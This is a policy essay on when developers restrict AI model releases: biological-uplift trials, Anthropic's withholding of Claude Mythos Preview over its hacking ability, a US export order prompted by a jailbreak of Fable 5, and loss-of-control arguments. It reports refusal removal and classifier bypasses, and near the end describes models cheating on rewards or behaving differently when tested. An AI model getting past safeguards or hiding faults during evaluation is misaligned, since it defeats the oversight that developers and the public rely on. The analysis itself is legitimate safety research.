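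The experiment confirmed that people can remove an open model's refusals, but could not show how much the model added to what participants would have found online. Gopal and colleagues nevertheless argued that more capable open models would let more people obtain biological weapons, and proposed making developers liable for catastrophes that resulted from publishing weights.

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive made the argument to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023). He described bias and misinformation as short-term risks of AI and loss of human control as a long-term one. He asked senators to concentrate on the medium term, two to three years away, when people might misuse AI for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". Anthropic had found that its models could supply some of the knowledge that attackers could not get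 from Google or textbooks, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would soon supply all of it if progress continued.

Amodei recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests before release. He also suggested approaching the long-term risks by working on more imminent ones "that serve as practice for them", much as OpenAI's staff had thought of GPT-2. Senators from both parties expressed alarm about biological attacks, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

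A day after the hearing, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described the work behind the testimony. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing what they could get from the company's model. Anthropic thought that an unprotected model could help an attacker more than the internet alone, but that the effect was "likely small today". It withheld the detailed findings because it considered them too sensitive, and it still wanted to compare the model with a search engine.

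In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, although nobody had yet published such a comparison.

### The missing comparison with search

In late 2023, a pseudonymous blogger called 1a3orn checked the sources on biological risk that Seger and colleagues had cited. The resulting essay, *Propaganda or Science*, found no good evidence that models give people information they cannot easily find elsewhere, or that lack of this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon.

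Soice and colleagues did not compare chatbots with search engines, and 1a3orn found most of the alarming information with a few searches. Gopal and colleagues drew up their checklist of necessary information from online sources and scientific papers, so at least experts could find it without a model. Anthropic based its claims on data that outsiders could not inspect. 1a3orn also objected that one charity had funded most of the organisations behind these papers.

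Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that models make complex subjects easier to understand, even when the information is available elsewhere. 1a3orn repeated their argument with Google search in place of language models. The new version was just as plausible, but few people would accept it as a reason to ban search engines.

Most people who replied to the essay conceded that the experiments were weak but defended the forecast. Some readers pointed out that Seger and colleagues were warning about future models, not existing ones. 1a3orn agreed that the essay should have paid more attention to this distinction, but complained that the paper moved between dangers in the indefinite future and policies that should start soon.

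One of Gopal's co-authors agreed that the study would have been more rigorous with a search-only group and that it did not show a significant increase in risk from existing open models, but described models as cheap expert tutors. A beginner in a laboratory mostly needs to know which method to use and how to check that a step has worked, which a model can explain. 1a3orn replied that questions like these are innocent in themselves, so a well-guarded hosted model would answer them too. If the most useful help looks like ordinary teaching, keeping the weights private prevents little of it.

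Secrecy made the argument harder to settle. An employee of SecureBio, the organisation where several of the researchers worked, said that people in the field partly relied on evidence that would be dangerous to publish. The employee admitted that someone could also misinterpret secret evidence. 1a3orn answered that an organisation seeking new laws on the basis of secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach", and should pay trusted critics to work with it.

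The critique was right about the 2023 studies, but a missing control group leaves the size of an effect unknown and doesn't show that there is none. Several people also asked why a model that sped up medical research would not speed up work on weapons. 1a3orn thought that speeding up all laboratory work by 40 per cent, including terrorists', would probably still be good for the world. That is plausible if attack and defence benefit equally, but Gopal and colleagues pointed out that COVID-19 spread around the world in weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took more than a year.

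### Measuring uplift on paper

Researchers then began to measure uplift, which is how much better people with a model do at a task than people without it. In January 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a red-team study, in which people play the attacker, for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to Walsh (2024), RAND recruited 15 groups of three to plan a hypothetical attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts judged how viable the plans were.

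RAND found that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. There were few teams, and RAND acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was in them. One unusually good planner could change the average substantially. Walsh warned against treating the result as conclusive, and said the same of a larger trial that OpenAI published days later.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants completed five written research tasks, which together covered the process from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. Specialists marked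 the answers without knowing who had used the model.

Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect any but very large effects. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift", and said nobody knew what increase would be meaningful in practice. Participants also found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected, which supports 1a3orn's point about search.

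The trial cannot show whether the experts gained more because of their expertise or because of weaker safeguards. OpenAI had given them a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used a version that could.

By 2025, the results of trials that scored written plans looked more worrying. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes small controlled studies in which novices using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its latest model at the time, did somewhat better than people without a model. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. When Anthropic ran a similar trial of its next model, Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. These scores are marks for written plans, and a plan with twice the marks is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

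### The laboratory trial

The strongest evidence on physical laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials to imitate the steps of producing a virus. They received objectives and safety training but no instructions on how to do the work.

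The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, with chatbots blocked, and the other 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, which screen out dangerous requests. The people who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be how many participants completed all three core tasks.

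| Success on all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group succeeded, as did four in the group with models. The difference is far too small to show that the models helped or hindered. So few people succeeded that the trial was also much less informative than planned. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, it would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

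Hong and colleagues therefore also compared the groups on each task. The group with models did better on four of the five, and 69 per cent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it, although the analysis gave an 86 per cent probability that they helped. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

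A modest gain on each task could compound across a whole project. If a model made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all five would be more than five times as likely. The trial gave no sign of such compounding. Its pooled analysis estimated only a 1.32-fold improvement across the three core tasks together, again with a wide interval. But participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, and someone with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success.

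The trial took place two years after Amodei told the Senate that models might fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. Its results are evidence against the idea that by mid-2025 a chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists. They are weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who could have more time and experienced colleagues. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Two of its funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI developers), advised on the design but had no authority over it.

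### Why written and laboratory results differ

Also in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported that models often raised novices to the level of experts or higher on biology tasks done on a computer. Both results can be right, because a person can copy a model's correct answer in a written task without fully understanding it. In a laboratory, they have to put the answer into practice, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why.

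Tests of the models themselves can also mislead, because the questions are written in technical language by experts, who can usually spot a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and participants with models requested the correct materials no more often than those without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show how a skilled person carries out the work by hand. Over the eight weeks, participants with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

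Laboratory results can also understate what models make possible. Forty per cent of the participants given models never uploaded a picture to them, and all received only four hours of training in using models. However, people who used models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result.

Written trials are best at detecting whether a model gives people information they lack, and laboratory trials show whether beginners can act on it. Neither predicts the number of attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. A model that does little for beginners might still save a trained biologist months of work, which a trial of beginners would not reveal.

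### Guarded release

Developers had to decide before the laboratory results were available. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Classifiers checked conversations and blocked a narrow range of requests connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic strengthened its security against theft of the weights. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it could not rule this out after its own trials, including the one with the written plans.

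OpenAI made a similar choice in July. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own policy, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI added monitoring and other safeguards, and released the product to paying customers.

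The burden of proof had shifted since 2023. 1a3orn had wanted evidence of added danger before anyone restricted a model, but Anthropic and OpenAI now added safeguards because they could not show that their models didn't add danger. This is reasonable when an error could kill millions of people and the precaution does little harm. Classifiers mainly inconvenience biologists whose legitimate questions they block by mistake, whereas withholding a model takes it away from everyone. An unproven risk can therefore justify using classifiers even when it doesn't justify withholding the model.

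It is less clear how much the safeguards prevent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that safeguards did not meaningfully stop novices from completing dual-use tasks. Developers may deliberately allow some of these tasks, since dual-use work is also legitimate science. When a model's weights are open, users can remove the safeguards altogether, as OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss.

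In 2026 Anthropic used two thresholds for a model's help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic safeguarded its strongest models as if they had reached CB-1. In June 2026 it published a system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

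This finding concerns skilled teams, while the 2023 warnings were mostly about amateurs. Hong and colleagues tested novices with older models, so their trial cannot confirm or refute the finding. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. In response to biological risks, the large developers mostly added safeguards to their models and still released them. But Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of what the model could do to software.

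## Automated hacking and orders from governments

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it is very good at finding vulnerabilities (mistakes in software that an attacker can use to break in) and writing working exploits (code that takes advantage of them). This skill helps both attackers and defenders, because a company can fix a vulnerability in its own program and a thief can use the same vulnerability to break in.

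A programmer can also repair a flaw permanently. Once people install the repair, the exploit stops working on their machines, however good the attacker's model is. A developer worried about hacking can therefore give its model to defenders first, so they can repair the worst flaws before attackers get a model as good.

This plan works only if the head start is long enough and people make and install the repairs.

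### Anthropic's decision of April 2026

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It expected this ability to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use it safely, and said the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It hoped to release models of this class eventually, but first wanted safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output.

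Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Its eleven partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

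A few dozen partners can protect many people, because a fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the fix. The programme does much less for hospitals that run old equipment or for small companies that write their own software.

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The developers had fixed both flaws before the announcement, so Anthropic could describe them publicly.

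Anthropic also tested how well the model could write exploits for the Firefox browser. The Decoder reports that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. But Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that the test covered only one of the browser's layers of defence, so these exploits could not have taken over a user's computer. Most of them also relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. The test is good evidence that the newer model is much better at writing exploits, but it is a poor measure of how easily an attacker could break into a current browser.

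Anthropic also had commercial reasons for a limited release. Understanding AI suggests that the company lacked the computing power to serve such an expensive model widely, and that it might want to keep rivals from learning from it. Once the free credits ran out, the model cost five times as much as Opus 4.6. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*).

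### Tests by the AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks of this kind. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, it did about as well as other leading models on easier tasks.

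The harder test was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. The model failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

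A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Chance could easily account for the rise from three to six successes on the 32-step attack. The industrial simulation is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

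Even a 30 per cent success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. In a real company, though, a failed attempt might alert the security staff. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack.

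The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute had not tested the model on well-defended networks and could not say whether it would succeed against them, but Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model cannot reliably attack such networks.

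### How much other models could already do

Other models had found serious flaws before Mythos Preview. Axios reported that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding such flaws.

Maintainers of open-source software had noticed the change too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said the AI-written security reports he received had been obviously wrong or of low quality until they suddenly improved. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. The Decoder treats their accounts as independent support for Anthropic's warning. If other models were already finding real flaws, as these accounts also suggest, withholding Mythos Preview would not stop attackers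 from finding many of the same ones.

Anthropic later conceded that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, but maintained that they could not find the most sophisticated ones or exploit them as effectively. This distinction matters for measuring the added harm, because a weaker model that finds a known flaw when directed to the right part of a program might not have found it in millions of lines of code. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. The Firefox and 32-step tests measured more of the other parts, and Mythos Preview did clearly better than Opus 4.6 on both.

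It is less clear how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other companies' models. In April, Graham expected rivals to release similar models in 6 to 18 months. In February, the institute had estimated that models' cyber ability was doubling every 4.7 months. By May, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the institute's forecast of progress, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The newer version of Mythos Preview still outperformed GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's lead was probably shorter than Graham had thought.

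### Whether defenders made the repairs

In *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on 22 May 2026, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The software company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

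Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and there the repairs went more slowly. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

(Anthropic sent some reports to maintainers without checking them first, so the later rows are not strict subsets of the earlier ones.)

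Six independent security firms did most of the checking. Of the flaws examined, 91 per cent were confirmed as real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. If 62 per cent of the rest are also that serious, the model found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in these projects.

Anthropic explained that maintainers usually have 90 days to act on a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time still remained. The company had probably also missed some unannounced repairs. But it acknowledged that the reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. After a repair is ready, users still have to install it.

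The AI Security Institute has estimated that leading open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If this applied to Mythos Preview, models of similar ability that anyone could download would appear between August and November 2026. That is enough time for any one repair, since maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by the model, and the usual practice is to give users about another 45 days to install the fix before publishing the details. But to deal with all 3,900 flaws in four to seven months, maintainers would have to repair between 130 and 220 a week, and by late May they had repaired 75 in total.

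Companies with paid staff can work faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Opus 4.7 was already public, so these fixes did not depend on access to Mythos Preview.

Partial repairs also reduce the risk by less than the share of flaws repaired, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a program has ten serious flaws and an attacker's model has a 30 per cent chance of finding each, the attacker has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. If defenders repair eight of the ten, the chance falls to 51 per cent. Repairing four-fifths of the flaws therefore cuts the chance of a break-in by less than half, and the remaining risk comes from the two left unrepaired.

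A delay of a few months therefore helps most with widely used software whose makers can repair it quickly, and does almost nothing for old machines that nobody updates. Anthropic described the period when people discover flaws quickly but repair them slowly as a new source of risk.

### Comparison with GPT-2

According to Understanding AI, Mythos Preview was the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer delayed general release for fear of serious disruption to society. Nearly every premise in the case for restricting it was stronger than it had been for GPT-2.

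| Premise | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Wrote fluent text, about half of it unusable | Found flaws that developers confirmed and repaired; completed a simulated network attack |
| Use | Monitors found no misuse | Criminals and governments had already used earlier models for hacking |
| Added harm | People could easily write fake news themselves | Much better at exploits than Opus 4.6, but public models could already find many flaws |
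| Effect | Students copied it in six months, and the delay repaired nothing | Defenders could repair flaws during the delay, though not fast enough to repair them all |
| Balance | Researchers could not easily check OpenAI's work | Defenders outside the programme had weaker tools |

The evidence of misuse has changed the most. In 2019, OpenAI's staff had to look for signs that anyone wanted machine-written propaganda. By 2026, a hacker had reportedly used Claude to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government, and Amazon had announced that Russian hackers had breached more than 600 firewalls with the help of AI tools. Hackers also earn a steady income from their work, so a developer does not have to speculate about their motives, as it does with bioterrorists.

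The premise about effect improved less. In both cases, other organisations were close behind.

### One model, two products

OpenAI restricted its models' hacking abilities in a similar way. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework. This was its first launch with that designation, and it called the decision precautionary. In the framework's 2025 version, "High" meant that a model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. "Critical" was for more dangerous models, such as one that could create working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

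OpenAI also gave vetted users access to cyber abilities that it limited for others, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing a model similar to Mythos Preview and would offer it only to a few companies through this programme.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the model's full abilities. OpenAI's restriction was narrower than Anthropic's in April, because OpenAI withheld certain functions and let people use the rest of the model.

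By then Anthropic was doing the same. On 9 June it had released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Fable 5 had classifiers that blocked dangerous requests about hacking, and Anthropic set them to block many harmless ones as well. Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model. It said that in the month before launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who wanted fewer restrictions.

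This arrangement lets millions of people use a model that can also attack software, but anyone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers gains some of the restricted abilities. A dispute over one such bypass, called a jailbreak, led the US government to intervene.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

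The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws. In one case it had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow jailbreak that revealed minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

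Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. More than 80 security executives and experts supported Anthropic's view that the government had overstated the threat, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

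In April Anthropic had emphasised how far its model exceeded others. In June it argued that a jailbroken Fable 5 had done nothing that other models could not, so by its account the jailbreak posed no marginal risk. These positions are consistent if the jailbreak gave access only to the model's ordinary abilities.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that the letter contained no explanation of the danger and that no transparent legal process governed the decision. Only days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company was also in a separate legal dispute with the Pentagon, so its supporters had reason to suspect a political motive.

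### The legal basis

Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government impose temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. It issued the order through an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it immediately needs a licence for a particular transaction. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular leading AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

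The main legal question was whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses a model on its servers. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. But users of Fable 5 only send and receive text, and never see the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that officials had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

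The government could reply that access to a model reveals some of the underlying technology, because people can use the model's answers to train another model (distillation). The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which is also possible but difficult. The rule on foreign nationals inside the United States does not cover the version that a computer runs. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought it was a better argument that an answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build hacking tools that the law already controls. But Commerce had restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

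In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, as saying the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict online access at all. One company sued on 23 June.

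In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of advanced models on the list of controlled exports. This fit export law better than a control on use does, because a company that sends weights abroad transfers the model itself. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying that it had stifled American innovation. Thirteen months later, the same administration applied export controls to the mere use of a model.

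The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where officials can monitor physical goods. This is a good objection to controls on weights that someone has already published or stolen. It is weaker for hosted models because the developer can cut off access overnight, as Anthropic did, although Anthropic could not cut off access for foreigners alone.

### How the order ended

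Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic had maintained that the technique allowed only routine defensive work, so by its own account the change added little safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

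### Denying foreigners access or preventing misuse

A government may restrict a model because anyone might misuse it, or because it wants to keep the model from foreign powers. DW reported that US officials feared that foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could exploit flaws that the models found. An American criminal with the same jailbreak could attack the same software, but the order did not forbid Anthropic to give such a person access.

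The order was too narrow to prevent misuse, since a Russian intelligence officer could try to use an account in an American's name. It was also too broad for a measure against hostile states, because it covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Rozenshtein pointed out that those engineers might have been needed to fix the safeguards. Once Anthropic had disabled the models for everyone, American defenders lost access too.

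The two grounds also need different evidence. To argue that a jailbreak makes misuse more likely, officials have to show what it lets people do that they could not do with other models. To justify denying a model to China, they have to show that Chinese agencies lack an equivalent and that the restriction would keep the model from them. Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7 counts against the order on both grounds, at least for the abilities in Amazon's report. The finding does not apply to Mythos 5's stronger abilities, which the jailbreak did not unlock.

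The settlement suggests that officials were mainly worried about Fable 5's safeguards. They lifted the order after Anthropic improved a classifier that applied to users of every nationality, which would not have resolved a concern about foreigners in particular. Nationality still mattered for Mythos 5, since American organisations regained access first while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for foreign partners.

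### Requests without orders

While the order was in force, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. The preview started on 26 June with around 20 partners, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had agreed "at their request" but did not want such a process to become the long-term default (Fortune, 2026). This limit excluded most Americans too, so it fits better than the export order with the aim of preventing misuse by anyone.

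The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement about approving Fable 5. OpenAI may also have felt unable to refuse a request after seeing its chief rival lose two products overnight.

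The official relied on an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic. The order ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models and told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary system for working with developers before release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Under this system, the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

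Early access for government is a smaller version of the head start in Project Glasswing. Thirty days is enough to test a model, but the experience of the open-source maintainers suggests it is too short to fix many of the security flaws the model finds.

The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials are restricting a model to prevent misuse or to keep it from other countries.

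On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on controls and audits for their strongest models. Administration officials met them on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed that by the end of 2026 they would hire outside auditors and announce how they would ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a danger even when no user intends harm.

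## Loss of control and existential risk

People lose control of AI systems when the systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. In the worst case, humanity would die out or permanently lose the power to decide its own future. Unlike spam, weapons and criminal hacking, loss of control does not require a person who wants something harmful.

This danger has led to three arguments for restricting release, which people often run together:

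- Faulty aims: a model may pursue something that neither its developer nor its users want, and release puts it to work in many more places.
- Uncontrolled copies: people who have a model's weights can build a system that nobody controls, even if the original model behaved well.
- Racing: releasing any model, even a harmless one, spurs rivals on and leaves less time for safety research.

The arguments about loss of control call for different restrictions. Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers prevents uncontrolled copies. But a hosted model with faulty aims can still do harm, and a popular hosted service can intensify competition as much as published weights do.

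### Models with faulty aims

Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, through training. In reinforcement learning, for example, they reward the model for results such as a passed test, adjusting its weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The model may learn to cheat instead of doing the work. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of getting a model to do what people intend, and call a model "misaligned" if it does something else.

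The argument for withholding a misaligned model has four premises:

1. The model acts against people's intentions in some situations.
2. The developer cannot find this fault by testing, or cannot train it away.
3. Release puts the model in situations where the fault does serious harm.
4. Nobody notices in time to correct it.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains why training may not remove such faults. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, but this works only if the training covers enough situations. They can also train it on text that shows good behaviour, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to reach those goals.

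Rare faults are also hard to find. If a model did something harmful once in every 10 million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the fault. If customers gave the model 100 million tasks a day, it would do harm about ten times a day.

One reason to release a model gradually is that light use can reveal a fault that tests missed, while the damage is still small. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends widening access as evidence of safety accumulates. This approach relies on early failures being small and visible, and it works badly if the model can tell when someone is testing it and behaves differently once the test is over.

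A more serious objection is that the developer can keep running a model it withholds from the public. The developer's staff may give the model more access than any customer would, including to the code and computers used to build the next model.

### Open weights and systems that nobody controls

The argument about uncontrolled copies also has four premises:

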